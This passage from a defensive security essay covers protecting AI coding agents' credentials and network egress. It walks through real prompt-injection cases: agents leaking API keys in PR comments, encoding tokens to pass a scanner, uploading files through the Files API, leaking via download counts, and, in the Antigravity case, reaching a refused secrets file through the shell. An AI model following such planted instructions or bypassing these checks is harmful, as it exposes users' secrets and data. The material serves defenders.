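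Some technologies protect credentials from theft but not from misuse. A proof-of-possession token is useless to anyone who lacks the matching private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware from which they can't be exported, as passkeys do for people. Attackers who control the agent may still be able to use the key through the hardware, so the proposal adds human approval of individual actions.

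### What each credential puts at risk

The blast radius is the most damage a compromised agent could do with the access it has. A credential's blast radius depends on its scope (what it permits), its lifetime and whether the holder can use it to gain further access. The maintainers' three credentials differ a great deal. The table assumes that the repository token is the one GitHub creates automatically for each job.

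| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Paid calls on the team's account | Usually until someone revokes it | New agent sessions, if the provider hosts agents |
| Repository token | One repository | Until the job ends | Build scripts that later jobs run with their own credentials |
| Publishing token | Every package it may publish | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Credentials on machines that install a malicious release |

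The repository token is the best contained of these credentials, because GitHub limits it to the repository that holds the job's definition. It expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Many teams instead use a personal access token, which a developer creates by hand and which may cover all of that developer's repositories. GitGuardian found 581 ordinary personal access tokens and 104 of the newer, fine-grained kind among the working credentials in the Shai-Hulud data.

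Even a repository token with narrow permissions can lead to more access. Anyone who can change the code can change a script that a later job will run, and that job may hold production credentials. Goel says CI systems amplify an agent's privileges for this reason. Shai-Hulud used GitHub tokens more directly. When it found one, it registered the infected machine as a worker for the victim's CI jobs and added a deliberately vulnerable job that would run text posted in a discussion as commands. The attacker could keep this access even after the victim revoked the stolen token. GitGuardian had seen no serious attempt to use it by 27 November, three days after the main wave.

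The publishing token can cause the most widespread damage if stolen. Datadog Security Labs reports that the worm used npm credentials from a victim's disk to add malicious code to as many as 100 of that victim's packages. Each infected package then ran on the machines of the people who installed it and collected their tokens. Even if a stolen token can't create new ones, the attacker can keep collecting more from other people's machines.

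Leaked credentials often stay valid long enough for thieves to use them. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* quotes researchers who found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid when they checked. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had been exposed and valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked. GitGuardian attributes this to teams that can't replace a key without risking an outage.

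### Remove, narrow, shorten

NVIDIA advises operators to start the sandbox with few or no credentials and add only those the task requires, instead of passing on everything the host has. The maintainers should remove the publishing token first, because the agent can prepare and test an update without it, and a separate job that doesn't read public issues can make the release. Operators should also remove forgotten credential files from the home directory. On a cloud machine, they can use a firewall rule to block the agent's access to the metadata service.

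The next step is to narrow the credentials that remain. A token for one repository is better than a token for all of them, and a job that only analyses issues can use a read-only token. But permissions tend to be coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a permission to send email, which doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task that justifies the message. The maintainers can give their agent permission to change code, but an ordinary repository token can't limit it to changing the version numbers in the dependency list.

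Operators can then shorten the credentials' lifetime. A token that expires when the job ends is useless to a thief who looks through the stolen data a week later. Expiry does little against an automated attack, because a script that runs during installation can find and use a token within seconds. Short lifetimes also don't help while the attacker's code is still on the machine. For example, the metadata service issues temporary keys, but AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says new ones are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so code that remains on the machine can keep requesting valid keys.

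The maintainers' agent still needs a repository token to push its changes, and the harness still needs the model API key. The agent's code can steal any credential it can read, so the remaining step is to put both where that code can't read them.

### Credential brokers and placeholders

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. *Caging the Agents* describes a simple one, which runs in a container beside the agent's. To call a model provider, the agent sends the request, without a key, to the broker's address on the same machine. The broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. It also limits how often the agent can call, how much data the agent can send and which destinations the agent can reach. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't read the keys.

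Much existing software cannot start without a key, however, and placeholder substitution solves this. The operator gives the program a string that grants no access, and the program puts that string in its request where the key would go. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the string with the real key as the request leaves. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway does so only after it has checked that the agent is authorised to make the call. For encrypted web traffic, the proxy must decrypt the request, insert the key and encrypt it again, so the operator has to set up the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.

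The proxy also has to replace each placeholder only in requests to the service it belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would insert the real key into the request.

Kenney and colleagues tested for this in their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, which adds keys to outgoing requests. Code they ran inside the sandbox could make an authenticated call to GitHub. They searched for the key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and in 12 common locations for credential files, and did not find it. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none of the responses contained the key. All 16 of their checks passed, but the test was small and left out some obvious attacks, such as a permitted site that redirects the request elsewhere.

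In the test, a connection to an economic data service failed, harmlessly, because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service reads it from the web address. A broker has to be configured for the way each service accepts credentials, which makes it more work to maintain than an environment variable.

Brokers can handle more than web requests. CapSeal, a prototype, also performs actions over SSH itself, so the agent can have a command run on a remote server without holding the key to that server. Jin and colleagues have published a plan for testing CapSeal against prompt injection, but the plan doesn't show that it works.

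### How Anthropic moved its tokens

Anthropic made this change in Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), the company at first kept the credentials in the same container as the harness, the session log and the sandbox where Claude's code ran. An attacker therefore only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens found there, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

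The redesign moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container as a tool, sending it a command and receiving text back. Credentials for external tools sit in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls one of these tools, the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to fetch the right credentials from the vault and makes the call itself, so even the harness never handles the credentials.

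For code repositories, Anthropic instead used an access token to download the repository while setting up the sandbox, then built the token into the local git remote so that Claude could push and pull without handling it. Git normally saves a remote's address, along with any token in it, in a file that any command can read, and the April post doesn't explain what would stop the agent's code from reading the token. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), which Anthropic published in June, lists tokens for GitHub repositories among those that stay in the vault until a proxy fetches them.

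Anthropic had other reasons for the redesign besides security. In the old design, a session was lost when its container failed, and engineers had trouble debugging containers that held users' data. The new design also let the model start without waiting for a container, which cut the typical delay before the first output by roughly 60%. Separating credentials from code therefore doesn't necessarily slow an agent down, although Anthropic was rebuilding a large hosted service, and a small team would have to adopt or build a broker.

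### Whether a narrow token is enough

The best reason to limit the token's permissions and lifetime, and do nothing more, is to avoid running another service. If the agent's token can only push changes to one repository and expires within an hour, an attacker who steals it gains little beyond what they could do by misusing it inside the agent's environment. The maintainers could accept that risk.

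Anthropic calls narrow scoping "an obvious mitigation" but objects that it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which gets weaker as Claude becomes more capable. The objection is convincing for credentials whose uses are hard to list, such as a token that can change code, because a change to a build script can give the attacker whatever credentials the next job holds. It matters much less for a token that can only read public data, since even a highly skilled attacker couldn't do much with it. Anthropic sells the alternative to narrow scoping, though its argument doesn't depend on that.

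Moving a credential into a vault doesn't remove the need to narrow its permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25 before and after introducing their vault. The score for finding a key in the running environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's own judgements, not measurements. The small improvement still makes sense, because the service accepts a token for any action its permissions allow, wherever the token is kept.

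### When the agent asks the broker

Keeping a credential in a broker doesn't by itself stop an attacker from misusing it through the agent. Suppose the maintainers move their publishing token to a broker and allow the agent to request releases. A stranger then uses an issue to persuade the agent to add a malicious package and publish a new version. When the agent asks the broker to publish, the broker recognises the agent and uses the token to release the malicious version, without the token ever leaking.

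The broker or the harness therefore has to check the action as well as the identity of the agent. Bouras and colleagues built such a check, CapScope, into a coding agent's harness. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and it predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness turns the prediction into a fixed set of permissions. Each permission is a pair $\mathrm{Cap}[e, \varphi]$, where $e$ is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and $\varphi$ is a test on the details of the request. The harness carries out a call to tool $t$ with arguments $\mathbf{a}$ only if the agent holds a permission for which

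$$\mathit{eff}(t) = e \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(\mathbf{a}) = \text{true}.$$

If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets only the permissions it needs for its part. In the example of the false signing key, the sub-agent that runs the tests and reads the notice has no permission to edit source files, so the harness refuses the edit.

Across 75 runs per condition, the attacker's action succeeded 3 times with CapScope and between 33 and 47 times under the three alternatives. The agent completed 68 of the 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it, so the protection interfered little with the work, though the experiment covered only five small Python tasks.

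CapScope derives its permissions from a trusted request, which the maintainers' agent doesn't have because a stranger's issue starts the job. The only trusted text is the team's standing instruction to change dependencies and publish releases, so any permissions based on it would include publishing. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still misuse authority that the operator granted deliberately. They also recommend using a sandbox alongside CapScope, because CapScope doesn't control what a permitted test command runs.

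## Open outbound network access

The maintainers' CI machine accepts no connections from outside, as is normal for CI machines. This protects it from attackers who scan the internet for servers, but not from code already running on it. That code can open a connection itself, and the maintainers let the CI job connect to any address.

### What an outgoing connection gives an attacker

The obvious use of open outbound access for an attacker is exfiltration, which means moving data out of an environment to someone not entitled to it. A malicious installation script can read the job's three tokens and send them to the attacker's server in a single web request.

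Outbound connections carry data both ways, so an attacker can also use them to download code. The script in the package can be a few ordinary-looking lines that download the real program, so a reviewer of the package never sees the malicious code. The shell downloaded its program in much the same way in Trail of Bits' attack through Go tests.

The code can also keep fetching instructions from the attacker's server, run each one and send back the output. Security engineers call this command and control. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it, because the machine behind the firewall opens the connection and the instructions arrive as replies. Command and control greatly helps an attacker, who otherwise has to guess which files and tools the machine has and fit the whole attack into text written in advance. The IBM team that attacked the GitHub issue assistant opened this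 kind of connection from the assistant's container.

### The channels

Attackers can send stolen data out through direct web requests, domain name lookups, package registries or the services that the agent uses for its work. A direct request to the attacker's server is the simplest route and the easiest to block, because the agent has no reason to contact that server. Blocking only uploads is not enough, because code can put stolen data in the address of an ordinary web page request.

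The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as github.com into the numeric addresses that computers connect to. A program requests an address from a nearby server, called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, the query is passed on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that the agent's code includes in a name it looks up, and can send data back in the answer. The code never connects to the attacker's server, so a filter on web traffic doesn't block the exchange.

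Operators can close this channel by sending all web traffic through a proxy and giving the sandbox no resolver of its own. The program gives the proxy the name, and the proxy can check it against a list before looking it up. The security firm Pluto Security tested the containers of Anthropic's Managed Agents in April 2026 and found that they work this way and that lookups of arbitrary names fail. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that the channel survives even the strictest network policies. Its argument is that operators inspect web traffic but treat name lookups as infrastructure, and that a sandbox "either resolves names or barely functions". The drawback of relying on a proxy is that a program that can't use one has no network access at all.

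Package registries are hard to block when an agent has to install software. Anyone can publish to the large public ones, so an operator who allows access to a registry also allows code from strangers. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of a model on programming tasks, gives an example that involves no attacker. In some tasks, the model had to repair a project written in Go. The public registry for Go packages serves any later version of the same project, including the one that contains the repair, and copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same version labels. A rule that allows the registry's domain therefore also lets the model download the answer. An attacker could also use a registry to steal data, by supplying a publishing token for their own account that the agent's code then uses to upload the data as a package.

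The services an agent needs for its work are the hardest channel to restrict, because an operator can't block them without stopping the work. A coding agent needs its code host and its model provider, and many agents also need email or a messaging app. All of these accept data from their users and show it to other people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) therefore recommends rules inside the application as well as on the network, such as a list of the accounts an agent may contact in a messaging app.

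### What a filtering proxy can check

An operator who wants to allow only some destinations usually sets up a filtering proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. A firewall rule enforces this by blocking every connection from the sandbox except those to the proxy. To reach a website, a program sends the proxy the site's name. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist and either refuses the request or connects to the site and relays data between it and the program.

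The firewall alone can't make this decision well. *AgentBouncer* (2026) explains that, at the operating system level, installing a package and sending secrets to an attacker both look like a connection to a numeric address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A list of permitted numeric addresses would also go out of date, because external services change theirs. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, calls for rules based on domain names.

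Nearly all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". Once the program in the sandbox and the website have set up the encryption, a simple proxy can't read which page the program requests, whether it is uploading or downloading, or which account it uses. The proxy can read only the site's name, which is supplied by the program, and the program may be the attacker's.

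This makes domain fronting possible. Many websites share a hosting network, so an attacker's code can give the proxy the name of a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted request, name a different site on the same network. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox can potentially bypass the allowlist this way, because the built-in proxy relies on the name it receives. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a system for testing coding agents, also checks the site name in the unencrypted opening of a TLS connection. It blocks the connection if that name and the one given to the proxy point to different hosts, or if a permitted name leads to an internal address. *Who Grades the Agent?* concludes that a permitted name can't hide another destination, but the proxy doesn't check the name inside the encrypted request, which is the one domain fronting usually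 relies on.

A proxy can read the whole request if the operator lets it decrypt the traffic, which a proxy that inserts credentials already does. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* applies an ordered list of rules on the host, the page address and the type of request, and refuses anything that no rule permits. The one in *AgentBouncer* also checks the body of the request. With rules this specific, an operator can permit downloads from one GitHub project and nothing else on the site. But someone has to learn how each service arranges its addresses in order to write the rules, and whoever runs the proxy can read everything the agent sends.

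Mistakes in these set-ups are easy to miss because a sandbox with a hole in it still runs the agent's work normally. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, tests every sandbox before the agent starts. The tests include direct attempts at forbidden connections and attempts to get around the rules with nested shells, numeric addresses, unusual ports and child processes. They also check that permitted connections still work. The researchers discard any sandbox that fails.

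### Files that left through Anthropic's own service

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine can access the user's files only in the folder the user has chosen and in Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine. A proxy limits outgoing traffic to an allowlist, which has to include api.anthropic.com because the product calls the model through it.

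An outside researcher showed Anthropic how an attacker could still get files past the proxy. The attacker hides instructions in a file, along with an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and places the file in the user's folder. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uses the attacker's key to upload them to the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allows the upload because api.anthropic.com is on its list, and the files end up in the attacker's account.

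The attacker stole no credentials in this case and supplied a key instead, so keeping the user's keys outside the machine made no difference. A broker protects those keys, but it does not protect the documents, customer records or unpublished code that the agent is supposed to read.

Anthropic now says that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, which was its earlier view, because the entry lets whoever controls the agent use every function at that domain. For example, an entry for api.anthropic.com permits both calls to the model and uploads to any Anthropic account.

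To fix the problem, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes on only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer.

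The fix works because Anthropic knows its own service in detail. The operator of an ordinary agent would have to do the same analysis for every domain on the list, often without knowing how the service works. Access to the model provider, at least, can be restricted more simply. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes a system in which the agent sends its model requests to a relay, which adds the key and by default forwards only requests for the model's output. This also blocks tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, whose traffic would never pass through the operator's proxy.

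### "Comment and Control"

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan describes attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Each agent read a stranger's text on GitHub, ran commands and posted the resulting secrets back on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them, so the attacker didn't need a server. Guan worked on two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

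Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. An attacker opens a pull request with instructions in its title, which the software pastes directly into the prompt. The software starts Claude Code with no tool restrictions and with all of the job's environment variables. Claude runs a command that lists the running processes and their environment variables, and includes the output in its report. The software posts the report as a comment on the pull request, with the Anthropic API key and the repository token presented as a security finding. The same text appears in the job's log, where few people would notice it.

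Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues. An attacker opens an issue with instructions in the title and adds comments that press the agent further. The prompt includes the title and comments, and Gemini then posts its own API key publicly on the issue page.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended. It removes secrets from the environment of the commands it runs, scans its changes for secrets before publishing them, and has a firewall with an allowlist. The attacker writes an issue with a harmless visible request and puts the real instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page. A maintainer reads the harmless request and assigns the issue to Copilot. The command that Copilot runs has no secrets in its own environment, but it can read the variables of the parent process and of a tool server, which still have them. The command encodes what it finds and saves it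 to a file. The scanner checks for the usual patterns of GitHub tokens, so it misses the encoded ones. Copilot then pushes the file to GitHub as part of a pull request, which the firewall permits because Copilot has to push to GitHub to do its work. The attacker downloads the file and decodes four credentials.

Better engineering could have closed the gap in only one of Copilot's three defences, the removal of variables. Claude Code addresses the same weakness with an option to run commands in a separate process namespace. A scanner could detect more encodings, but an attacker can always choose another. The firewall worked as intended, and changing its list wouldn't have helped.

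The attacks on the other two agents show an even more basic limit of network restrictions, because an operator could have cut the agent's shell off from the network completely and still lost the key. Claude's command only had to print the secrets on the machine where it ran. The agent then included them in its written answer, which the surrounding software published, as it was designed to.

GitHub Actions starts the Claude and Gemini jobs automatically if the repository lets outsiders trigger them, while Copilot starts only when a person assigns it the issue. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that run on pull requests from outsiders' forks, so the attack through a title works only if the project has changed that default or the attacker has more access than a stranger. The default doesn't protect the maintainers in the example, because their job starts when someone opens or comments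 on an issue.

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and blocked the program that had listed the processes. It also said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that other standard programs can read the same information, though SecurityWeek reports in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that he did not attempt a full bypass after the change. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but did not change its tools. GitHub called the exposure of variables a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

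### A leak through a download counter

Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves web pages. It normally asks the user before visiting a new site, but Anthropic had pre-approved some sites, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, cites Anthropic's advisory and states that the approval covered the whole domain. The tool could therefore request any file on Hugging Face without asking the user, including files in an attacker's repository, even if the user had restricted which tools Claude could use.

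These requests can leak data even though they only download files. Hugging Face counts a request for certain files as a download. An attacker who gets text into Claude's prompt can have it request files in a pattern that encodes a secret, then work out the secret from the download counts. The channel is slow, but an API key is short enough to leak this way.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and every earlier version back to 0.2.54 had it. The official record gives it a medium severity of 6.0, partly because the attacker must first get text into Claude's context. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists a critical score of 9.1 under an older version of the same scoring system. The lower score seems closer to the practical risk, since the record's June 2026 assessment lists no known exploitation and describes it as not easy to automate. However, an attacker can easily get text into the context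 of an agent that reads strangers' issues all day.

Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have stopped this leak, because WebFetch isn't a shell command and the sandbox doesn't cover it. An operator who blocks network access for shell commands still has to check what the agent's other tools can reach.

An earlier flaw came from a similar misjudgement about commands. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes a list of supposedly safe commands so broad that an attacker could read a file and send out its contents without the user's approval.

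### What the products allow by default

Default settings matter because many operators never change them. The defaults in Anthropic's products alone range from no network access to full access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and *Choose a sandbox environment*, and on Pluto Security and Guan for the last two rows.

| Where the agent runs | Default for outgoing traffic | What to watch for |
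|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a user's computer, sandbox off | No network boundary on commands | Approval prompts and permission rules are the only check |
| Claude Code with its shell sandbox on | No domain permitted in advance; the user decides on each new one | Covers shell commands only |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which encloses all of Claude Code | Blocked until the operator lists domains | Still a research preview |
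| Anthropic's example development container | Firewall blocks everything not on its allowlist | Teams have to copy it and adjust the list |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Proxy with a default allowlist | The list is long |
| Managed Agents (April 2026) | Unrestricted | Limited mode still reaches some of Anthropic's own hosts |
| GitHub's Copilot agent (April 2026) | Firewall with an allowlist | The list includes GitHub |

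The user has to switch on Claude Code's shell sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, because a required package is missing, for example, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which needs the user's approval unless a permission rule already allows it. An administrator can turn off both fallbacks, and should for an agent that runs unattended.

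*Permission Denied* adapted the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions into a fixed list of 205 allowed domains. The list includes container image registries run by GitHub and Microsoft, and some entries cover many hosts. If each entry allows every function at its domain, nobody can realistically review everything the list permits. The list still blocks connections to a server that an attacker has set up for the attack, which is how most simple attacks work.

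Managed Agents had the most permissive default, although developers use it for agents that work without supervision. Pluto Security reports that a developer who followed the introductory guide got a shell, automatic approval of every built-in tool call and unrestricted internet access. Those settings provide code execution and open network access, and the developer adds credentials by putting a key in an environment variable instead of the vault. Anthropic's documentation did recommend limited mode for production. With that mode on, Pluto Security tried to bypass the proxy, connect directly to numeric addresses and reach the cloud metadata service, and failed each time.

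*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* surveyed AI agents and found that only some had even basic network filtering.

### What blocking outgoing traffic achieves and costs

Without network access, a malicious script can't send tokens to the attacker, download the rest of its program or receive instructions. The attacker has to put everything into the original text or package and gets no feedback if the attack fails. Blocking network access also works when the model has no reason to suspect an attack. After an exercise in which a phished employee had Claude send out cloud credentials, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, by blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

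Restricting network access can make an agent more convenient to use. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox for Claude Code, with the network closed by default, permission prompts fell by 84%, because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need a person's approval.

Without outbound network access, an agent can't install packages, call outside services or read current documentation. The maintainers' agent would be useless, since installing packages is its whole job. An allowlist restores much of this, but installations still fail when a package downloads a component from a host that nobody thought to list. Restrictions affect research tasks most. If a user asks an agent to compare ten libraries, neither the user nor the agent knows in advance which sites it will need, and an operator who permits the whole web for such tasks restores open outbound access.

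*Avalon-M1* makes restricted access more practical by changing the network rules partway through a job. Setup runs with broader access so that it can fetch packages and models. Before the agent's first command, the system switches to stricter rules and closes every existing connection, because a program started during setup could otherwise stay connected to the outside. The proxy can also log the requests it would have blocked while letting them through, so an operator can find which hosts a task needs before enforcing the list.

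This would suit an agent that works on a fixed set of dependencies. The maintainers' agent chooses packages after reading an issue, so they can't all be installed beforehand. The maintainers could still limit the job's network access to GitHub and the few registries that host most of their dependencies, and have a person handle the updates that this blocks.

### Leaks that wait for publication

A network filter controls what is sent out while the agent runs, but a secret can still get out later in the changes the agent made. Suppose the maintainers' agent runs without network access, and a separate job later publishes its changes. A malicious test reads a token during the run, encodes it and writes it into a file that looks like sample data. When the job publishes the next release, anyone can download the file. Copilot's pull request worked in much the same way, except that Copilot pushed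 the file itself.

The published work can also carry the attacker's code to machines with fewer restrictions. A changed build script can be harmless inside the closed sandbox, then run on a developer's laptop with that developer's keys and an open connection. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration can leave behind commands that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. It advises users to block that access and, after an unattended run, to review everything the session could write to.

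Reviewers can catch some of these leaks. The file in the Copilot attack was 158 kilobytes of meaningless characters in a pull request meant to fix a bug, and an attentive maintainer would have asked about it. A single token hidden in a project's test data is far harder to spot. This is another reason to keep the publishing token out of the agent's job, since the sandbox can't leak a token it never contained.

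## What the three produce together

The maintainers might give up one of the three conditions if that made their agent safe enough, which depends on what an attacker could still do with the other two.

### The eight combinations

The table assumes that the agent has received hostile text and follows it. When the agent has no code tool, "open egress" means one of its fixed tools can request any web address, and "readable credentials" means a fixed tool, such as a file reader, can return the credentials.

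| Code tool | Open egress | Readable credentials | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A false answer, or misuse of whatever the fixed tools can do |
| No | Yes | No | The conversation, and any documents the agent can read, leave in web addresses |
| No | No | Yes | A key appears in the agent's answer, which may be public |
| No | Yes | Yes | A key leaves in a web address, and the attacker uses it elsewhere |
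| Yes | No | No | Destroyed files, or malicious code hidden in the work the agent hands over |
| Yes | Yes | No | Remote control of the machine, theft of every file the agent can read, and attacks on other computers |
| Yes | No | Yes | Misuse of the keys at permitted services, or keys hidden in work that someone later publishes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Remote control, a search for every key, and use of those keys from anywhere for as long as they work |

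The rows with two conditions differ in severity. An attacker who wants one particular key and knows where it is doesn't need a shell, so the fourth row is nearly as useful to them as the last. The last row is far more useful than the fourth to an attacker who knows nothing about the machine, because command and control lets them explore it. The credentials column leaves out other valuable data, such as customer records.

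*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's code before it runs, instead divides all injections that do real damage into those that move private data to an unauthorised destination and those that trigger something outside the agent's permissions. The second category is too narrow for the maintainers, whose agent has permission to publish releases. An attacker who got it to publish a malicious release would be using that permission.

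### What a code tool adds to the other two

A shell can let an agent read a credential that the operator thought was protected. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an example from November 2025 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his website. By default, Google's coding editor Antigravity refused to open files that a project had told Git to ignore, which usually include the file of secret keys. The security firm PromptArmor created a web page that posed as an integration guide, with instructions in tiny type asking the agent to collect cloud credentials and some code, then visit a web address containing that data. The agent's file tools refused to open the secrets file. The model's recorded reasoning shows that it then considered the shell, which didn't apply the same rule, and it printed the file that way.

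The stolen data left through Antigravity's browser tool, whose default allowlist included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. The restriction on files failed because a second tool could also access them, and an operator can't fix that by adding rules to the first tool.

A code tool also lets an attacker change the form of stolen data. In the "Comment and Control" attack on Copilot, encoding the stolen tokens was enough to get them past a scanner. An attacker can use code to try one way of sending the data out after another, using any program on the machine or writing a new one.

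A fixed tool offers only the channels its designer gave it, although the designer may not know about all of them. In September 2025, Noma Security attacked Salesforce's Agentforce through a form that collects sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about an enquiry, instructions hidden in it made the agent add an image to its answer, with customers' email addresses in the image's web address. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the attacker. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one had expired, so the researchers registered it. The same month, a researcher showed that Notion's agent could leak a client list through its search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms.

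The attacks on Salesforce and Notion didn't need a shell. Salesforce could close the leak by correcting its list of domains, and Notion could do so by stopping its search tool from accepting addresses. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists more than a dozen similar leaks in well-known products and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that leaked the data. The vendor of an agent with a shell can't close the channels one at a time, so a boundary outside the agent has to limit all of them together.

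### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is the best-known description of a dangerous combination in AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending its owner's data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, builds on it. The table compares the two with the combined configuration.

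| Condition | Combined configuration | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text can reach the agent | Assumed, not counted | Counted | Counted (A) |
| Something worth taking or using | Readable credentials | Any private data | Private data or sensitive systems (B) |
| A way out | Any destination | Any channel that could carry stolen data | Any external communication (C) |
| Power to change things | Counted as a code tool | Not counted | Counted, as an alternative to communication (C) |

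The trifecta is broader than the combined configuration in most respects. It doesn't require a code tool, the private data can be an inbox, and data can leave without open network access. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed only listed destinations, but an attacker could still collect the user's files through one of them.

The relationship between the three can be written as a chain. Let $H$ mean that hostile text can reach the agent, $K$ that it has a code tool, $E$ that egress is open and $S$ that credentials are readable. Let $P$ stand for private data and $X$ for a channel that could carry it out. Then, provided the credentials give access to something that matters,

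$$H \wedge K \wedge E \wedge S \;\Rightarrow\; H \wedge P \wedge X \;\Rightarrow\; A \wedge B \wedge C.$$

Any agent that has code execution, open network access and credentials, and also reads strangers' text, therefore meets all the conditions of both the trifecta and Meta's description. An agent can meet either description without having all three capabilities. An email assistant can satisfy the trifecta without running code, and an agent that reads strangers' requests and can delete production records has all of Meta's properties even if it can't send anything out.

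Some later writers have extended the trifecta to cover such actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, attributes to Microsoft a version in which the third condition is the ability to "communicate with and act upon external services". That version also covers harms such as installing software and changing system settings. Willison's original covers only data theft, so people using the same term may disagree about whether an agent qualifies.

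### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session requires supervision, such as human approval. A session ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window, which contains none of the earlier text.

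Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. An attacker could email it instructions to forward the whole inbox. The developer can let it read email only from trusted senders (removing A), run it without access to real data (removing B), or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). The maintainers' agent has all three because it reads public issues, holds the team's tokens, and publishes releases.

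The rule also allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. It might research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. By then its context may contain hostile instructions, but the agent has no way to send out what it reads.

Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. In an update to his November 2025 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can write and communicate freely, but not with systems that matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label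 to "lower risk", and Willison's post shows both versions of the diagram.

The new label is more accurate, but Ayzenberg's reply depends heavily on what "sensitive" means. By his reading, a build script is a sensitive system if a later job runs it with production credentials. An operator thinking of databases and passwords would probably not have listed it.

The security researcher Michael Bargury raises another criticism in his notes on the rule, published as mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), where he asks whether changing "state" includes changing the agent's own internal state. This matters for any agent with a memory. *ASTELD* describes how an attacker could rewrite the memory files of OpenClaw, a popular self-hosted agent, so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. The new session starts with a clean context window but then loads the attacker's instructions from those files.

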